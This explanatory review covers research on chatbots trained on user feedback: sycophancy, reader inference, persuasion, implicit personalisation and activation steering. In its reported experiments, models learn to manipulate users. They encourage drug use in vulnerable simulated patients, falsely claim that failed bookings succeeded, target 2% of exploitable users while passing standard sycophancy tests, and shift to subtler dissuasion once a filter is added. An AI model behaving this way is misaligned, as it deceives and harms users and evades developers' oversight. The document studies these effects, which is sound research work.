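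The training method is Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from separate examples of good and bad responses. It suits thumbs-up feedback because real users typically rate a single response, while the Bradley–Terry approach needs two responses to the same prompt.

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 starting prompts for the experiment. They cover 28 sub-environments, such as gambling or flight booking, in four broader environments. Harmful behaviour emerged in all four within a few rounds. Larger models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became much more harmful. But the four environments reward quite different things.

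| Environment | What the simulated reader rewards | What the model learned | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political questions | Agreement with the reader's ideology, which the question hints at | Strong agreement, however extreme the view | Reader inference |
| Therapy talk | Support for something harmful that the reader wants to do | Encouragement, even of theft or drug use | Validation of a stated desire |
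| Booking assistance | Not hearing about an error | False claims that a booking had succeeded, or doubts about the trip | Persuasion that works on any reader |
| Action advice | A good experience after taking a risky action | Silence about the risks | Persuasion that changes what the reader does |

In the political environment, the rating model receives a label such as "conservative" or "socialist" and an instruction that this reader prefers responses in line with that ideology. The chatbot receives only the question. To be rated highly, it has to infer the reader's ideology and agree with it. The simulation does not measure whether the reader's opinion changes.

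The paper's best-known result comes from the therapy environment. Williams and colleagues call it targeted manipulation, but in the terms used here it is closer to tailored sycophancy. For readers with a spending problem, for instance, the rating model's instructions state that the reader would like the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend. The chatbot responds once, the model rates the response, and the conversation ends. Encouragement might sway a real person's decision, which is why the behaviour is dangerous. But the simulated reader makes no decision, so the reward doesn't depend on changing one.

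The booking-assistance task requires no knowledge of the individual reader. The booking tool always fails, the reader can't see the failure, and the rating model's instructions mention that the reader doesn't like errors. A reader who believes the chatbot's account of the booking ends up with a false belief. When the experimenters added another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk readers out of making them, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather. This behavior was harder to detect than the lying.

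The reward depends on what the reader later does only in the action-advice environment. There, the reader is unsure about doing something, for example trying online bingo. After the chatbot gives advice, another model estimates the probability that the reader will go ahead, and the simulation draws the outcome from that estimate. Readers who go ahead enjoy it and give higher ratings in the rest of the conversation. Training greatly increased the share of readers who took the harmful action. Williams and colleagues concede that this setup is unrealistic, but it shows that even a simple training method can teach a model to earn a reward that depends on the reader's behaviour.

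### Two exploitable readers in a hundred

Most people who ask a chatbot for help with an addiction would presumably not reward it for encouraging the addiction. The experimenters therefore included in the therapy environment both readers who reward encouragement and readers who reward advice against it. Even when only 2% of readers rewarded encouragement, the model learned to encourage them and give everyone else appropriate advice.

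The model could tell exploitable patients from the others because each conversation opened with notes on the patient, in the style of a chatbot's memory. Exploitable patients had traits suggesting that they were gullible or relied too much on the chatbot, and the others had traits suggesting independence. To show that the traits made the difference, the experimenters gave one model the same patient and message twice and changed only the traits. The patient, a restaurant owner three days off methamphetamine, got encouragement to take the drug in one case and help with staying clean in the other. This is tailoring in the causal sense that Jin and colleagues defined.

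Further experiments with an even mix of readers varied the cue:

- **Favourite colour.** The exploitable readers liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned to target them faster than it did with gullibility as the cue, perhaps because safety training had made it careful with gullible people.
- **Wording alone.** With no notes and only faint hints in the message, the model struggled to tell readers apart after one message but managed easily after two.
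- **No initial difference.** When the opening messages were identical, the model could learn about the reader only from later replies. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with exploitable readers and 20% of those with others.

The colour experiment shows that the model needs no understanding of vulnerability. It is enough that some visible trait goes together with the reward.

The last experiment also suggests a limit on targeting. In an even mix, harmful response rates of 75% for exploitable readers and 20% for others mean that about four in five harmful responses reach a reader who rewards them. If only 2% of readers were exploitable and the rates stayed the same, the figure would be about 7%, and most harmful responses would earn bad ratings. Williams and colleagues therefore expect the rates to depend on the mix. Their result for 2% came from notes that made it fairly plain which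 readers were exploitable, and a model with weaker cues might not earn more reward by targeting such a small group.

The experimenters also had a model write out its reasoning before it answered, but this reasoning is weak evidence about the mechanism. They pressed the model hard for its motives in the prompt, and earlier research has found that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer. In one case the model reasoned that the patient depended on its guidance and that it should validate his beliefs to keep him coming back. Far more often it justified harmful advice as good for the patient. Even with thousands of doctors described in the notes as certain that the drug would kill him, the model advised against it in only one of 20 responses.

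### Why the sycophancy tests missed it

A company that adopted standard sycophancy tests after the ChatGPT update of April 2025 could still have released these models. In one of the tests used in the experiment, the model answers quiz questions with or without a remark such as "I think the answer is" followed by a right or wrong answer, to see whether its accuracy changes. In another, it gives feedback on a poem, an argument or a piece of mathematics that the reader claims to like, dislike or have written. The therapy model trained with 2% exploitable readers scored the same on these tests as it had before training. The tests never triggered the behaviour because nothing in a quiz question resembles the notes on a gullible patient.

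A rare trigger can't fully explain the normal scores, because models trained only on exploitable readers often scored normally too, even though their harmful behaviour carried over to topics they had not trained on and sometimes to other environments. The tests probably also measure a different kind of agreement, since a model can decline to confirm a wrong quiz answer and still endorse a bad plan.

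Adding ordinary safety data to the training made matters worse in one respect, because it improved the test scores without reducing the harm in therapy talk. Using another model to judge the outputs worked better for therapy talk and politics, where the harm is obvious, than for booking and action advice, where a single response may look reasonable. This check also requires conversations like those in training, which usually only the developer has.

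### Paid raters and users

Williams and colleagues argue that users and paid annotators are both open to exploitation when they rate responses, since both have limited knowledge and attention. The important difference, they argue, is that a model usually knows nothing about the paid annotator who will judge its response. It can't adapt to that annotator's quirks, so only strategies that work on average across all annotators can succeed.

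If the hundred readers were paid raters whom the model can't see, the guesser would lose its advantage because it couldn't infer their views, but the persuader would keep its score. Training on such ratings would therefore still reward persuasion. The paper cites a study by Wen and colleagues (2024), in which training models on feedback from human annotators led the models to mislead the annotators about factual and coding questions.

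The separation is incomplete, however, because the rater often judges a conversation that somebody else started. Shapira and colleagues, for example, study rewards learned from labellers' rankings. If labellers favour responses that agree with the person who wrote the prompt, the model can still earn more reward by inferring that person's view. The advantage also shrinks when raters converse with the model, since it can infer their views from what they type.

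Developers often combine sources of feedback. Han and colleagues at Meta used a helpfulness score from expert annotators alongside the hearts that users left. As they put more weight on hearts, the helpfulness score fell by 4% and then by 16%, so annotators and users wanted different things. For Meta's social chat characters, Nie and colleagues used a curated preference model as the main reward and predictions of user behaviour as a supporting one, because user signals stayed noisy even after heavy filtering.

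### What the designers put in

Every change in a simulated reader goes back to a line of code or an instruction. Kasirzadeh and Evans note that they had to define the polarising effect themselves, which nobody would do with real users. In the borrowed simulation, readers warm to what they see by assumption. The political readers of Williams and colleagues have no mechanism for changing their minds, so even a brilliant argument against their ideology could not convert them. (The rating model might be swayed by such an argument all the same, since it is a language model reading text, but its instructions push the other way.)

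The designers of these experiments had to choose how easily simulated readers change their minds and how much they reveal about themselves. The reward for persuading readers or guessing their views depends on those choices, so the experiments can't show which a model trained on real people would do. They can show that training will produce either behavior when it is rewarded. Williams and colleagues base their argument on a weaker assumption, that at least a small minority of real users give feedback of the kind they simulated.

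Simulations with ready-made prompts also leave out some ways people adapt. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) points out that what users ask depends on the responses they got earlier. A model can therefore raise its score by leading people to send prompts it handles well, without getting better at answering any prompt. When the starting prompts come from a fixed set of 128,000, a response can't influence what the next reader asks.

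### Records of real readers and tests on real people

More recent work replaces some of the invented behaviour with data from real users. In *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulator on 435,000 samples from a short-video platform's logs. Each sample included a history of 150 events, from which the simulator learned to predict a person's likes, shares, dislikes and comments. A small recommender then proposed several items for the same history and was trained with the simulator's predicted ratings as the reward. It matched or beat much larger language models at picking the item a person preferred.

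This set-up rewards reader inference almost exclusively. The history stays fixed while the simulator compares the items, and no later step follows, so a strategy like the polarising detour gets no reward. The data may still reflect some influence, because the people in the logs had already seen many recommendations, which may have shaped their tastes. Kenton and colleagues raised this objection to click predictors.

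*Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) predicts several behaviours over several time spans instead of a single reaction, which helps developers diagnose reward hacking and penalise particular behaviours. That could expose a habit such as saying goodbye too often. But a model that is good at guessing readers' views and one that is good at changing them might both do well on every behaviour, because none of these measurements records what the reader thought beforehand.

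Han and colleagues used real readers for both the training data and the live test. The extra hearts came mostly from role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The optimised models' responses were about as long as before but more cheerful, and they ended with a follow-up question roughly half as often. A model can be more cheerful with everyone without guessing anything about the individual reader or changing anyone's opinion, so much of the gain may involve neither reader inference nor persuasion. However, the reward model's input included the preceding conversation, so the responses could still have been tailored to individual readers, and the experiment measured readers' reactions rather than their views.

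El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, come closer to isolating persuasion, because their model never sees its reader. It writes a sales pitch from a product description, a campaign statement from a candidate's biography, or a social media post from a news article. Twenty simulated people with different personas each choose between two versions, and the model trains on the one the majority prefers. In one variant, it also learns to predict the personas' comments. The model can learn what this audience likes on average, but it can't tailor a text to any one member.

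Training made the texts more popular and usually less honest. Harmful content increased in 18 of 20 comparisons across two models, two training methods and five measures of harm. In one model's social media posts, disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. The two exceptions came from the other model's social media posts, where disinformation fell under both training methods.

El and Zou then showed pairs of sales texts to real people and asked which would make them more likely to buy. Participants chose the trained model's text in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, close to the 55.9% that the simulated audience had given the same model. Reader inference can't explain this preference, since the model had no information about the participants. False claims can't explain much of it either, because the share of sales texts that misrepresented the product rose only from 2.28% to 2.60%. Even if every additional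 misleading text had won its comparison, that would account for about a third of a percentage point. Better wording or a better match with common tastes must explain most of the preference. The experiment doesn't show whether the texts persuaded anyone, because participants only compared two descriptions, and no control group rated its interest in the product without reading either.

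## Evidence that models infer who the reader is

Designers decide how much simulated readers reveal about themselves. With real people, three claims need separate evidence: that a model can infer a reader's trait when asked, that it does so unasked, and that the inference changes its response. A model might guess ages very well in a test but never do so in ordinary use. It might also recommend different films to two people without inferring anything about either of them.

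### Guessing when asked

Over two years, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has run dozens of studies, with over 80,000 participants, on how AI can influence people. AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) lists inference by AI models among the results. The talk *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* points out that how well an argument persuades depends on who the reader is and what they already thought, so a model that can guess these things may persuade better.

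A model in conversation can learn about people by reading faint cues or by getting them to talk. *Beyond Memorization* (2023) looked at both. Given only what people had written on Reddit, models guessed personal attributes correctly on the first try up to 85% of the time. The paper also describes a chatbot instructed to share made-up personal experiences and ask subtle questions until the user had revealed enough for a confident guess at their location, age and sex. Training on outcomes could teach a chatbot to question people like this if the answers helped it score better. But it doesn't always have this effect, since Meta's models asked fewer follow-up questions after training on hearts.

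People talking about their troubles may reveal a lot without such questioning. In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026) took 240 profiles from a US health survey and had one language model play each person in a chat with a second model, which never saw the profile. The model playing the person was told to speak briefly and treat personal information as private. A separate model then read the conversation and tried to recover 21 attributes, such as age, occupation, household region and severity of depression.

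The model recovered 33–41% of each profile. When it made an inference, its first guess was right 76.5% of the time, and one of its three guesses was right 94.3% of the time. These figures are consistent if the model guessed at about 43% of the attributes, because 76.5% of 43% is 33% and 94.3% of 43% is 41%. The accuracy figures therefore describe the easier attributes, not the whole profile. The test may also be circular, since a language model playing a depressed 50-year-old may give the same hints that another language model associates with depressed 50-year-olds. Wang and colleagues compared their conversations with transcripts of real counselling and found a similar overall amount of disclosure, but the hints could still be more stereotyped.

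Models have done less well with conversations from real people. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) tested whether models could infer people's sociodemographic traits from their conversation histories, both by asking the models and by examining their internal activity. The models struggled, especially when they had to state the answer. The conversations very rarely mentioned such traits explicitly. They came from paid participants in alignment research, who may write differently from people using a chatbot for their own purposes.

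The two results are compatible, because a conversation about low mood contains more evidence about a person than a conversation about a spreadsheet. But they make it hard to give one general accuracy figure for reader inference. Any such figure also needs a baseline for comparison. In the example of the 100 readers, 60 support a policy, so a model that always guesses "supporter" is right 60% of the time. Guessing from the wording of the question helps only if it is right more often than that.

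Guessing a trait is also a step short of guessing an opinion. Suppose a two-valued trait, such as being under or over 40, predicts a reader's view of the policy correctly 70% of the time, and the model guesses the trait correctly 76.5% of the time. If the errors are independent and equally common in both groups, the model gets the view right with probability

$$0.765 \times 0.7 + 0.235 \times 0.3 = 0.606.$$

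Agreeing with the guessed view would get about 61 thumbs-ups, compared with 60 for saying "yes" to everyone. Good demographic guesses can therefore be almost useless to a model trained on outcomes. Cues that directly indicate the opinion, such as a loaded word in the question, are much more useful.

### What ChatGPT writes down about people

None of these tests measures whether a model infers who the reader is without being asked. ChatGPT's memory feature offers some evidence from real use, because it stores short written notes about a person and brings them into later conversations. According to OpenAI's documentation, people can ask ChatGPT to save a note, or ChatGPT can save a detail that might be useful later without being asked.

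Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) obtained the notes for their ACM Web Conference paper, *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, through European data protection law, which entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds about them. Eighty regular ChatGPT users requested their data and donated it. The data included 2,050 memory entries from 65 of the 80 people. In the conversations that produced them, about one message in eleven led to an entry.

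To find out whether the user had asked for each entry, the researchers searched the preceding message for words such as "remember", "save" and "add to memory". They found a request in 84 cases, or 4%. The paper's headline figure, that ChatGPT made the other 96% without being asked, is probably somewhat too high, because a keyword search misses requests in unexpected words. It may also have missed requests in other languages, since the examples in the paper are all English and almost two-thirds of the participants lived in Europe. Even so, most entries would still be unrequested unless the search missed a great many requests.

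Saving a fact without a request is different from inferring it. Dash and colleagues had GPT-4o judge how each entry related to everything the person had written:

| How the entry relates to the person's own words | Share of entries |
|---|---|
| Directly stated or paraphrased | 77% |
| Logically inferred | 14% |
| Weakly supported | 5% |
| Not supported | 4% |

So most entries are notes on what people said. The 14% is about 290 entries, and some of the inferences among them are modest. One person asked for cheap meals that would give them more energy, and ChatGPT noted that they wanted to improve their energy levels through diet. Another asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT recorded that the user likes Nirvana, which the judge rated only weakly supported. Some of the unsupported entries probably drew on uploaded files that the judge didn't have.

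The content of the entries may matter more here than how ChatGPT arrived at them. About half contained psychological information, and 73% of those recorded a desire, meaning a preference, wish or goal. For a model trained only to get good ratings, a person's desires would be more useful than their age, since desires come close to describing what already suits them. The feature is meant to make later responses fit the person better, but counting entries can't show how often it does, or whether the better fit makes responses less accurate.

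Users didn't request these notes, but the notes aren't strictly spontaneous, because OpenAI built the tool that stores them and decided what it should store. The count may also miss most of the inference, because a model can use a hint within a conversation without storing a note. The system has changed since the researchers collected their data. According to InternetUA's *ChatGPT складає психологічний профіль кожного користувача* (2026), OpenAI introduced a more advanced memory in January 2026 that can summarise what it stores.

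### Changing who seems to be asking

To show that an inference alters the response, an experimenter would like to change only the model's picture of the reader. Jin and colleagues start from a causal diagram of how a model answers. The prompt $X$ has two effects inside the model. It determines the meaning $S$, which is what the reader wants to know, and it may lead the model to a guess $B$ about the reader's background. Both can then affect the response $Y$:

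$$X \to S \to Y \qquad \text{and} \qquad X \to B \to Y.$$

The paper calls the lower path *implicit personalization*. In symbols, it exists if, for some backgrounds $b_0$ and $b_1$,

$$P(Y \mid \mathrm{do}(B=b_0)) \neq P(Y \mid \mathrm{do}(B=b_1)).$$

The "do" means intervening to set $B$ to a value, rather than finding prompts where it already has that value. Without the intervention, a comparison would mix up the two paths, since people from different backgrounds also ask about different things.

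The trouble is that nobody could reach in and set $B$. It isn't an input, and when Jin and colleagues wrote in 2024, they judged that finding it among a model's internal numbers was beyond the available methods. They therefore changed it through the prompt, which they call *indirect intervention*:

1. Pick two backgrounds, such as American and British.
2. Take a question written in the style of the first.
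3. Rewrite it in the style of the second without changing its meaning.
4. Give both versions to the model and keep the two responses as a pair.
5. Repeat this for many questions.

Pairing holds the subject of the question constant, so any systematic difference within the pairs should come from the style. If each response has a score, the researchers average the differences within pairs, then recompute that average thousands of times with the signs of the differences flipped at random. If style had no effect, the real average would look like one of the recomputed averages. If responses are free text, the researchers measure the similarity within each pair and test whether the typical similarity falls below a chosen threshold. With more than two backgrounds, they use a stricter p-value threshold, such as 0.017 instead of 0.05 for three comparisons.

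The method works only if the rewriting in the third step preserves the meaning. If the meaning changes, the upper path from prompt to response also carries a difference, and we can't use the test to separate the effects of the two paths.

### Three tests of the method

The first case study uses 1,650 questions whose answers differ between the United States and Britain. Half are factual, such as what the national flag is, and half ask for opinions. GPT-4 worked words like "color" or "metro" into each question, and the researchers replaced them with "colour" or "tube" to make a second version. All seven models gave detectably different responses to the two versions. Average similarity between the responses was between 0.83 and 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1. Jin and colleagues say GPT-4 tailored its responses most, but its similarity of 0.85 was tied for the highest, which suggests it changed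 its responses least.

These numbers would be easier to interpret alongside the similarity between two responses to the *same* version, because language models often vary their wording anyway. Spelling is at least a clean manipulation, since "colour" and "color" mean the same thing.

The second study tests whether students who write in non-standard English get worse help. GPT-4 rewrote 518 essay prompts, taken from two standard English tests, in African American English and in the style of an English learner. Seven models then wrote the essays, and an automatic scorer graded them. Jin and colleagues conclude that only Alpaca, a small early model, wrote essays of different quality for the different groups. Their own p-values don't support that, because the scores of six models, all except Llama2-7B, differ significantly at the 0.017 threshold for at least one pair of styles. Alpaca's differences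 are larger, reaching 1.11 points, compared with at most 0.32 for any other model.

These results don't show that the other five discriminate against anyone, though. The gap between standard and African American English ran in opposite directions in GPT-4 and the Vicuna models. The rewriting also changed more than style. One original prompt ends with a request for specific reasons to support the answer, whereas its African American English version ends with "Why you say that?" A model could write a less detailed essay for the second version because it leaves out the request for specifics.

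In the third study, the cue is the reader's belief, stated at the start of the prompt, which is either true (the Earth is round) or false (the Earth is flat). The prompt then asks about something else, such as whether vaccination causes autism. GPT-4 answered 88.7% of the questions correctly after a true belief and about 7 percentage points fewer after a false one. The five Llama and Vicuna models lost between 7.7 and 9.5 points. Alpaca lost 2.6, and GPT-3.5-Instruct showed no loss, but both answered only about a quarter of the questions correctly even after a true belief.

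This study most resembles the guesser among the 100 readers. The reader has revealed one opinion, and the model responds as if it had guessed another. But the design loses the feature that made indirect intervention attractive, because a stated belief is part of the prompt's meaning. A false sentence might lower accuracy no matter who believes it, since a language model tends to produce text similar to what came before. Attributing the same false belief to the reader's neighbour would be a useful control. If accuracy fell just as far, the model would be reacting to the sentence and not to the reader.

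### A signal inside the model

Researchers have since found ways to look inside a model for information about the reader. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called *activations*. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that tries to predict a fact from these numbers. In 2024, Chen and colleagues used probes to predict users' demographic attributes from the context they had provided, as part of work on a dashboard to make chatbots more transparent. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it in its response.

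Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, connect a model's activations to its response. They had GPT-4o write matched conversations for 50 scenarios, each with five exchanges. In one version, every user message contains a cue associated with a group, such as a Kwanzaa celebration or the slang phrase "no cap". The neutral version replaces the cues with filler but keeps the topics of the chatbot's turns the same. Neither version names a group, and both end with the same request for five film recommendations.

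The experiment covered nine groups (three by race, two by gender and four by age) and five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The models always output their most probable next word, so chance variation couldn't produce a difference between the two lists of films, whereas it may have affected the similarity scores for British and American spelling.

Yan and colleagues measured the change in two ways. They compared the plot summaries of the two lists. They also had GPT-4o count how many of the five films were stereotypically associated with the group, and subtracted the count for the neutral version. At least one measure showed a significant change in 31 of the 45 combinations of model and group. Cues associated with Black people and with children changed the recommendations of all five models, while cues associated with White people changed none, possibly because the default list already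 resembled what the models would recommend to them.

For the internal signal, the researchers recorded the activations at the end of the film request, in those layers that an earlier test had shown to carry the effect of the cues. If $A_{\text{cue}}$ and $A_{\text{neutral}}$ are the activations after the two versions, and $A_{\text{request}}$ those for the film request alone, the strength of the signal is

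$$s = \frac{\lVert A_{\text{cue}} - A_{\text{neutral}} \rVert}{\lVert A_{\text{request}} \rVert},$$

which is the distance between the two internal states relative to the usual size of the numbers.

Across the 50 pairs of conversations, a stronger signal tended to go with a larger change in the recommendations. The highest of several dozen correlations was $r = 0.87$, for cues associated with Asian people in Llama-3-8B, where the signal accounted for about three-quarters of the variation. Among the cues that worked on every model, the correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.85 for Black people and from 0.39 to 0.80 for children, depending on the model and the measure. For many of the other age cues, they were close to zero. The correlation was generally strongest where the recommendations changed most.

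A high correlation doesn't show that the signal represents a kind of person. The formula measures the distance between two internal states but not the direction of the difference, so it would also register a difference in subject matter. The model might recommend children's films to someone who mentions playground games because it takes them for a child, or because playgrounds and children's films appear together in its training text. Yan and colleagues link cues to activations and activations to recommendations, but they don't claim that the model first identifies the reader's group.

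The distinction affects how far the behaviour will generalise, even though the reader gets the same films either way. A model that had inferred that the reader was a child could also apply that inference to a question about medicine, which a model that only followed the topic could not do. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* favours the topic explanation for real conversations. In high-stakes questions, models often gave significantly different answers to different groups, but the differences were small, and some came from odd associations with what people had talked about. For example, models were more likely to recommend seeing a doctor to people who had discussed animals and pets.

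### Removing the signal

The strongest evidence that the activations matter comes from changing them. Yan and colleagues averaged the differences between cued and neutral conversations to get one direction for race, one for gender and one for age. Then, while the model was writing its recommendations, they altered its activations $h$ along one of these directions, $\hat v$:

$$h' = h - \alpha\,(\hat v \cdot h)\,\hat v.$$

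Setting $\alpha = 1$ removes the entire component of the model's activations along that direction. The experiments also used higher values, up to 5. At $\alpha = 5$, the component has the opposite sign and four times its original size.

They tested this on the three smaller models, in conversations that mixed two kinds of cue, such as race and age. In Qwen3-8B, altering the race direction at full strength cut the share of films with a racial association by 12.8 percentage points when age cues were also present and by 9.2 points when gender cues were present, or roughly half a film in a list of five. Altering a random direction by the same amount changed almost nothing, so the effect depends on which direction they alter.

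Telling the model to ignore demographics worked less well than the internal change. On the measure based on plot summaries, the internal change moved Qwen3-8B's recommendations between 2.5 and 9.2 times as far as the instruction did. In Mistral-7B, the instruction sometimes moved the recommendations toward the stereotype. The models kept most of their general ability, with accuracy on a broad knowledge test falling by at most 2.8 points.

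Removing one trait without affecting the other was much harder. The targeted films became significantly rarer in seven of the 18 combinations of model, cues and target, and the films associated with the other trait stayed as common as before in only three of those seven. Some examples show how much the outcome varied. The changes are in the share of recommended films, in percentage points, at whichever strength reduced the targeted films most.

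| Model and cues in the conversation | Trait removed | Films associated with that trait | Films associated with the other trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, race and gender | Gender | −16.9 | +0.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, race and gender | Race | −3.0 | +0.2 |
| Mistral-7B, gender and age | Age | −2.4 | +2.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, race and age | Age | +1.8 | −2.6 |

In the last row, trying to remove age reduced the race-related films but not the age-related ones. In Qwen3-8B, both kinds fell, the race-related films by 13.0 points and the age-related films by 10.4.

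The way the cues combine may be part of the reason. When a conversation contained two kinds of cue, the researchers could reconstruct much of the internal difference by adding the differences that each kind produced alone, but only if those came from the same scenario. With differences from another scenario, the quality of the fit dropped from 0.65 to about 0.10 (1 would be perfect). So most of the effect of "age" on the activations is specific to the conversation, and an averaged direction captures only the part that conversations share. Two kinds of cue together also moved the recommendations 28% to 38% less than the sum of their separate effects.

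The removal experiments were also limited to film recommendations and conversations written by GPT-4o, and no model had more than 8 billion parameters. Yan and colleagues didn't check whether a probe could still find the trait after removal, so the model may still have encoded it even though its answers no longer reflected it. Some of the tailoring is also welcome, since a child who asks for films should probably get children's films.

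Changing a model's activations can also tailor its answers to a particular reader. *UPSHIFT* (Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's activations before and after a user asks for changes, such as a shorter answer or a missing derivation. It averages the difference over many conversations with that user and adds this average to the activations when the model answers a new question. For 40 simulated users, this raised the rating of Qwen3-8B's responses by 241 Elo points, which on the usual Elo scale means winning about four comparisons in five. A control using other users' averages showed that the gain depended on using the right user's. However, the judge was another language model, working from a professional profile that didn't mention how the user liked to be answered. The result shows that a compact internal signal can carry one simulated user's preferences to new topics,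 but we don't yet know whether real people would notice.

### Where the path ends

All of this evidence is about how the reader affects the model's response. The guessing tests end when the model makes a guess about a person, and the film experiments end when it lists titles. None of the studies asked readers afterwards whether the response had changed their minds.

Even good internal evidence doesn't show whether a model is persuading readers or only inferring who they are. Suppose researchers found a direction in a model's activations that reliably separated opponents of a policy from supporters. The guesser would use it to decide when to say "no". A persuading model would use the same direction to pick the argument most likely to win over an opponent. Probe results would look alike for both models, and in both the signal would be strongest where the response changed most.

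Removing the direction would reduce thumbs-ups for both the guesser and the targeted persuader, which could no longer fit its argument to the reader. It would not affect a model that uses one argument for everyone. A drop in thumbs-ups would therefore show that the model had relied on reader inference, but not whether it had used the inference to agree with people or to change their minds. An experimenter could find that out only by removing the direction in a trial with people and measuring their opinions as well as their ratings.

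## Trials of models selected for changing people's minds

The 2025 study of political persuasion by Hackenburg and colleagues measured readers' opinions directly. In some conversations, the system used a reward model to choose each reply by how far it was likely to shift the reader's opinion. In about half, the system also had a profile of the reader. The study therefore tests a model optimised to change minds and shows how much knowing the reader adds to persuasion.

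### A score that agreement cannot raise

The study consists of three experiments, which ran between December 2024 and May 2025. The researchers recruited 42,357 people through Prolific, a site where people take surveys for pay. Some joined more than once, so people took part 76,977 times in total.

Participants rated a political position before and after talking to a model that had to argue for it. Each received one of 707 positions at random, for example that the UK should let the police use live facial recognition in public, and explained their initial view in writing. They then talked with one of 19 models for two to ten turns, with an average of seven turns and nine minutes. The model had instructions to hide its aim and to strengthen the view of anyone who already agreed. Most of the control group chatted with a model about neutral subjects such as cats or e-books.

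The guesser in the example of the 100 readers got its thumbs-ups by agreeing with people. That would not work here, because the model could not choose its side and only a difference from the control group counts. Knowing the reader can still help, but only by making the argument for the assigned position more effective. The design is therefore good at detecting persuasion, but it can't show whether a model free to take either side would try to persuade anyone.

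### The best of twelve replies

To build the reward model, Hackenburg and colleagues took 56,283 conversations from the first experiment and cut each one off after every turn. They trained a version of GPT-4o to predict from each fragment how persuasive the whole conversation would be. They also trained it to predict the reader's next message, whether the reader would mark the latest reply as compelling, and how the reader would rate the conversation. These extra tasks were meant to prevent overfitting, but predicting the reader's next message is also good practice in reader inference.

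In the later experiments, a chat model wrote 12 or 20 candidate replies at each turn, and the participant saw the one that the reward model scored highest. This is best-of-$N$ selection, which does not change the chat model. The table gives the effect on opinion compared with the control group, in percentage points.

| Chat model | Without the reward model | With the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.93 | 8.97 |
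| Llama-3.1-405B | 7.64 | 9.76 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 8.62 | 8.89 |
| Grok-3 | 9.05 | 9.66 |
| GPT-4.5 | 10.51 | 11.78 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 11.76 | 12.74 |

The two Llama models are open, so anyone can download and retrain them. Across the open models, including versions with extra fine-tuning, the reward model added 2.32pp. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that this made the smallest model, which many people could run themselves, at least as persuasive as the August version of GPT-4o. For the commercial models, the average gain over two experiments was only 0.63pp, with no gain in the first. Heavily trained models may write similar candidates, which leaves the reward model little to choose between. It also had to choose among replies written under the same prompt, so a system that could switch strategies might gain more.

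A second method did worse. The researchers fine-tuned the open models on about 9,000 conversations in which people's opinions had moved further than their starting opinion and background would predict. This added 0.26 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. One person's change of opinion is a noisy measure, and many of the selected conversations probably involved people whose opinions moved for reasons unrelated to what the model wrote.

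OpenAI's own training mattered more than either method. The March version of GPT-4o was 3.5 percentage points more persuasive than the August version, and the researchers believe the two are the same size and differ only in their later training. A developer can evidently make a model much more persuasive through ordinary product work, perhaps without meaning to.

What did the reward model exploit? Let $x$ be everything it knows about the conversation and the reader, and $y$ a candidate reply. Its prediction can be split into

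$$\hat v(x,y) = a(x) + b(y) + c(x,y),$$

where $a$ is how easily this reader moves whatever the model writes, $b$ is how well the reply works on readers in general, and $c$ is how well it suits this one. All 12 candidates go to the same reader, so $a$ adds the same amount to each and has no influence on the choice. Spotting an easily persuaded reader therefore gains nothing here, whereas it could help a company that chooses whom to contact. The 2.32pp must come from $b$, from $c$ or from both.

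$b$ includes persuasion that works on everyone, while $c$ includes targeted persuasion. But $c$ also includes relevance, because a reply that answers the reader's last question suits this conversation better than it suits others, even if the model guesses nothing about who the reader is. The experiments can't separate relevance from targeted persuasion, because the reward model read the conversation so far even when it had no profile.

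### What a profile added

The researchers tried three ways of using information about the participant. In the first experiment, they put the participant's initial rating and written explanation into the model's prompt. In the second, they also fine-tuned models on conversations, about half of which came with such information. In the second and third, they gave the information to the reward model. Later profiles also included the participant's age, gender, education, ideology, party, political knowledge, trust in AI, confidence in their initial opinion and how important the issue was to them.

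The average gain of 0.43pp covers all three methods and has a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64. The effect without a profile was 8.5pp, so adding a profile increased it by about 5%. The next table shows the gain from a profile in the later experiments, in percentage points.

| Chat models | Without the reward model | With the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Open, second experiment | +0.25 | +0.89 |
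| Open and fine-tuned, second experiment | +0.02 | +0.94 |
| Commercial, second experiment | −0.20 | +0.78 |
| Commercial, third experiment | +0.77 | +0.35 |

In the first three rows, a profile helped more when the reward model picked the replies, as we would expect if the reward model had learned which replies suit which people. In the last row, it helped less. Each figure has a margin of error of at least 0.6 points, so even experiments this large can't establish the pattern.

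Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people differ little in how they respond to a given message, since tailoring can only help to the extent that they differ. That is a reasonable reading, but 0.43pp is the value of a profile *on top of* a conversation. A participant who typed several messages about facial recognition may have told the model most of what the profile contained. A model that inferred nothing about its readers and a model that inferred everything could both gain little from a profile, the first because it can't use one and the second because it doesn't need one. (Trials with single messages avoid this difficulty.)

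The study gives some evidence of how much the model could have gained from participants' replies. Some participants read a 200-word persuasive message instead of having a conversation. The message moved opinions by 6.1pp when GPT-4o wrote it and by 6.9pp when GPT-4.5 did. The effect of a conversation with the same model was larger by 2.9pp and 3.6pp respectively. A message written before the reader could respond therefore had about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation. Half of these messages drew on a profile, but none could draw on a reply. The remaining third probably overstates what the replies contributed, because seven turns also contain far more argument than 200 words.

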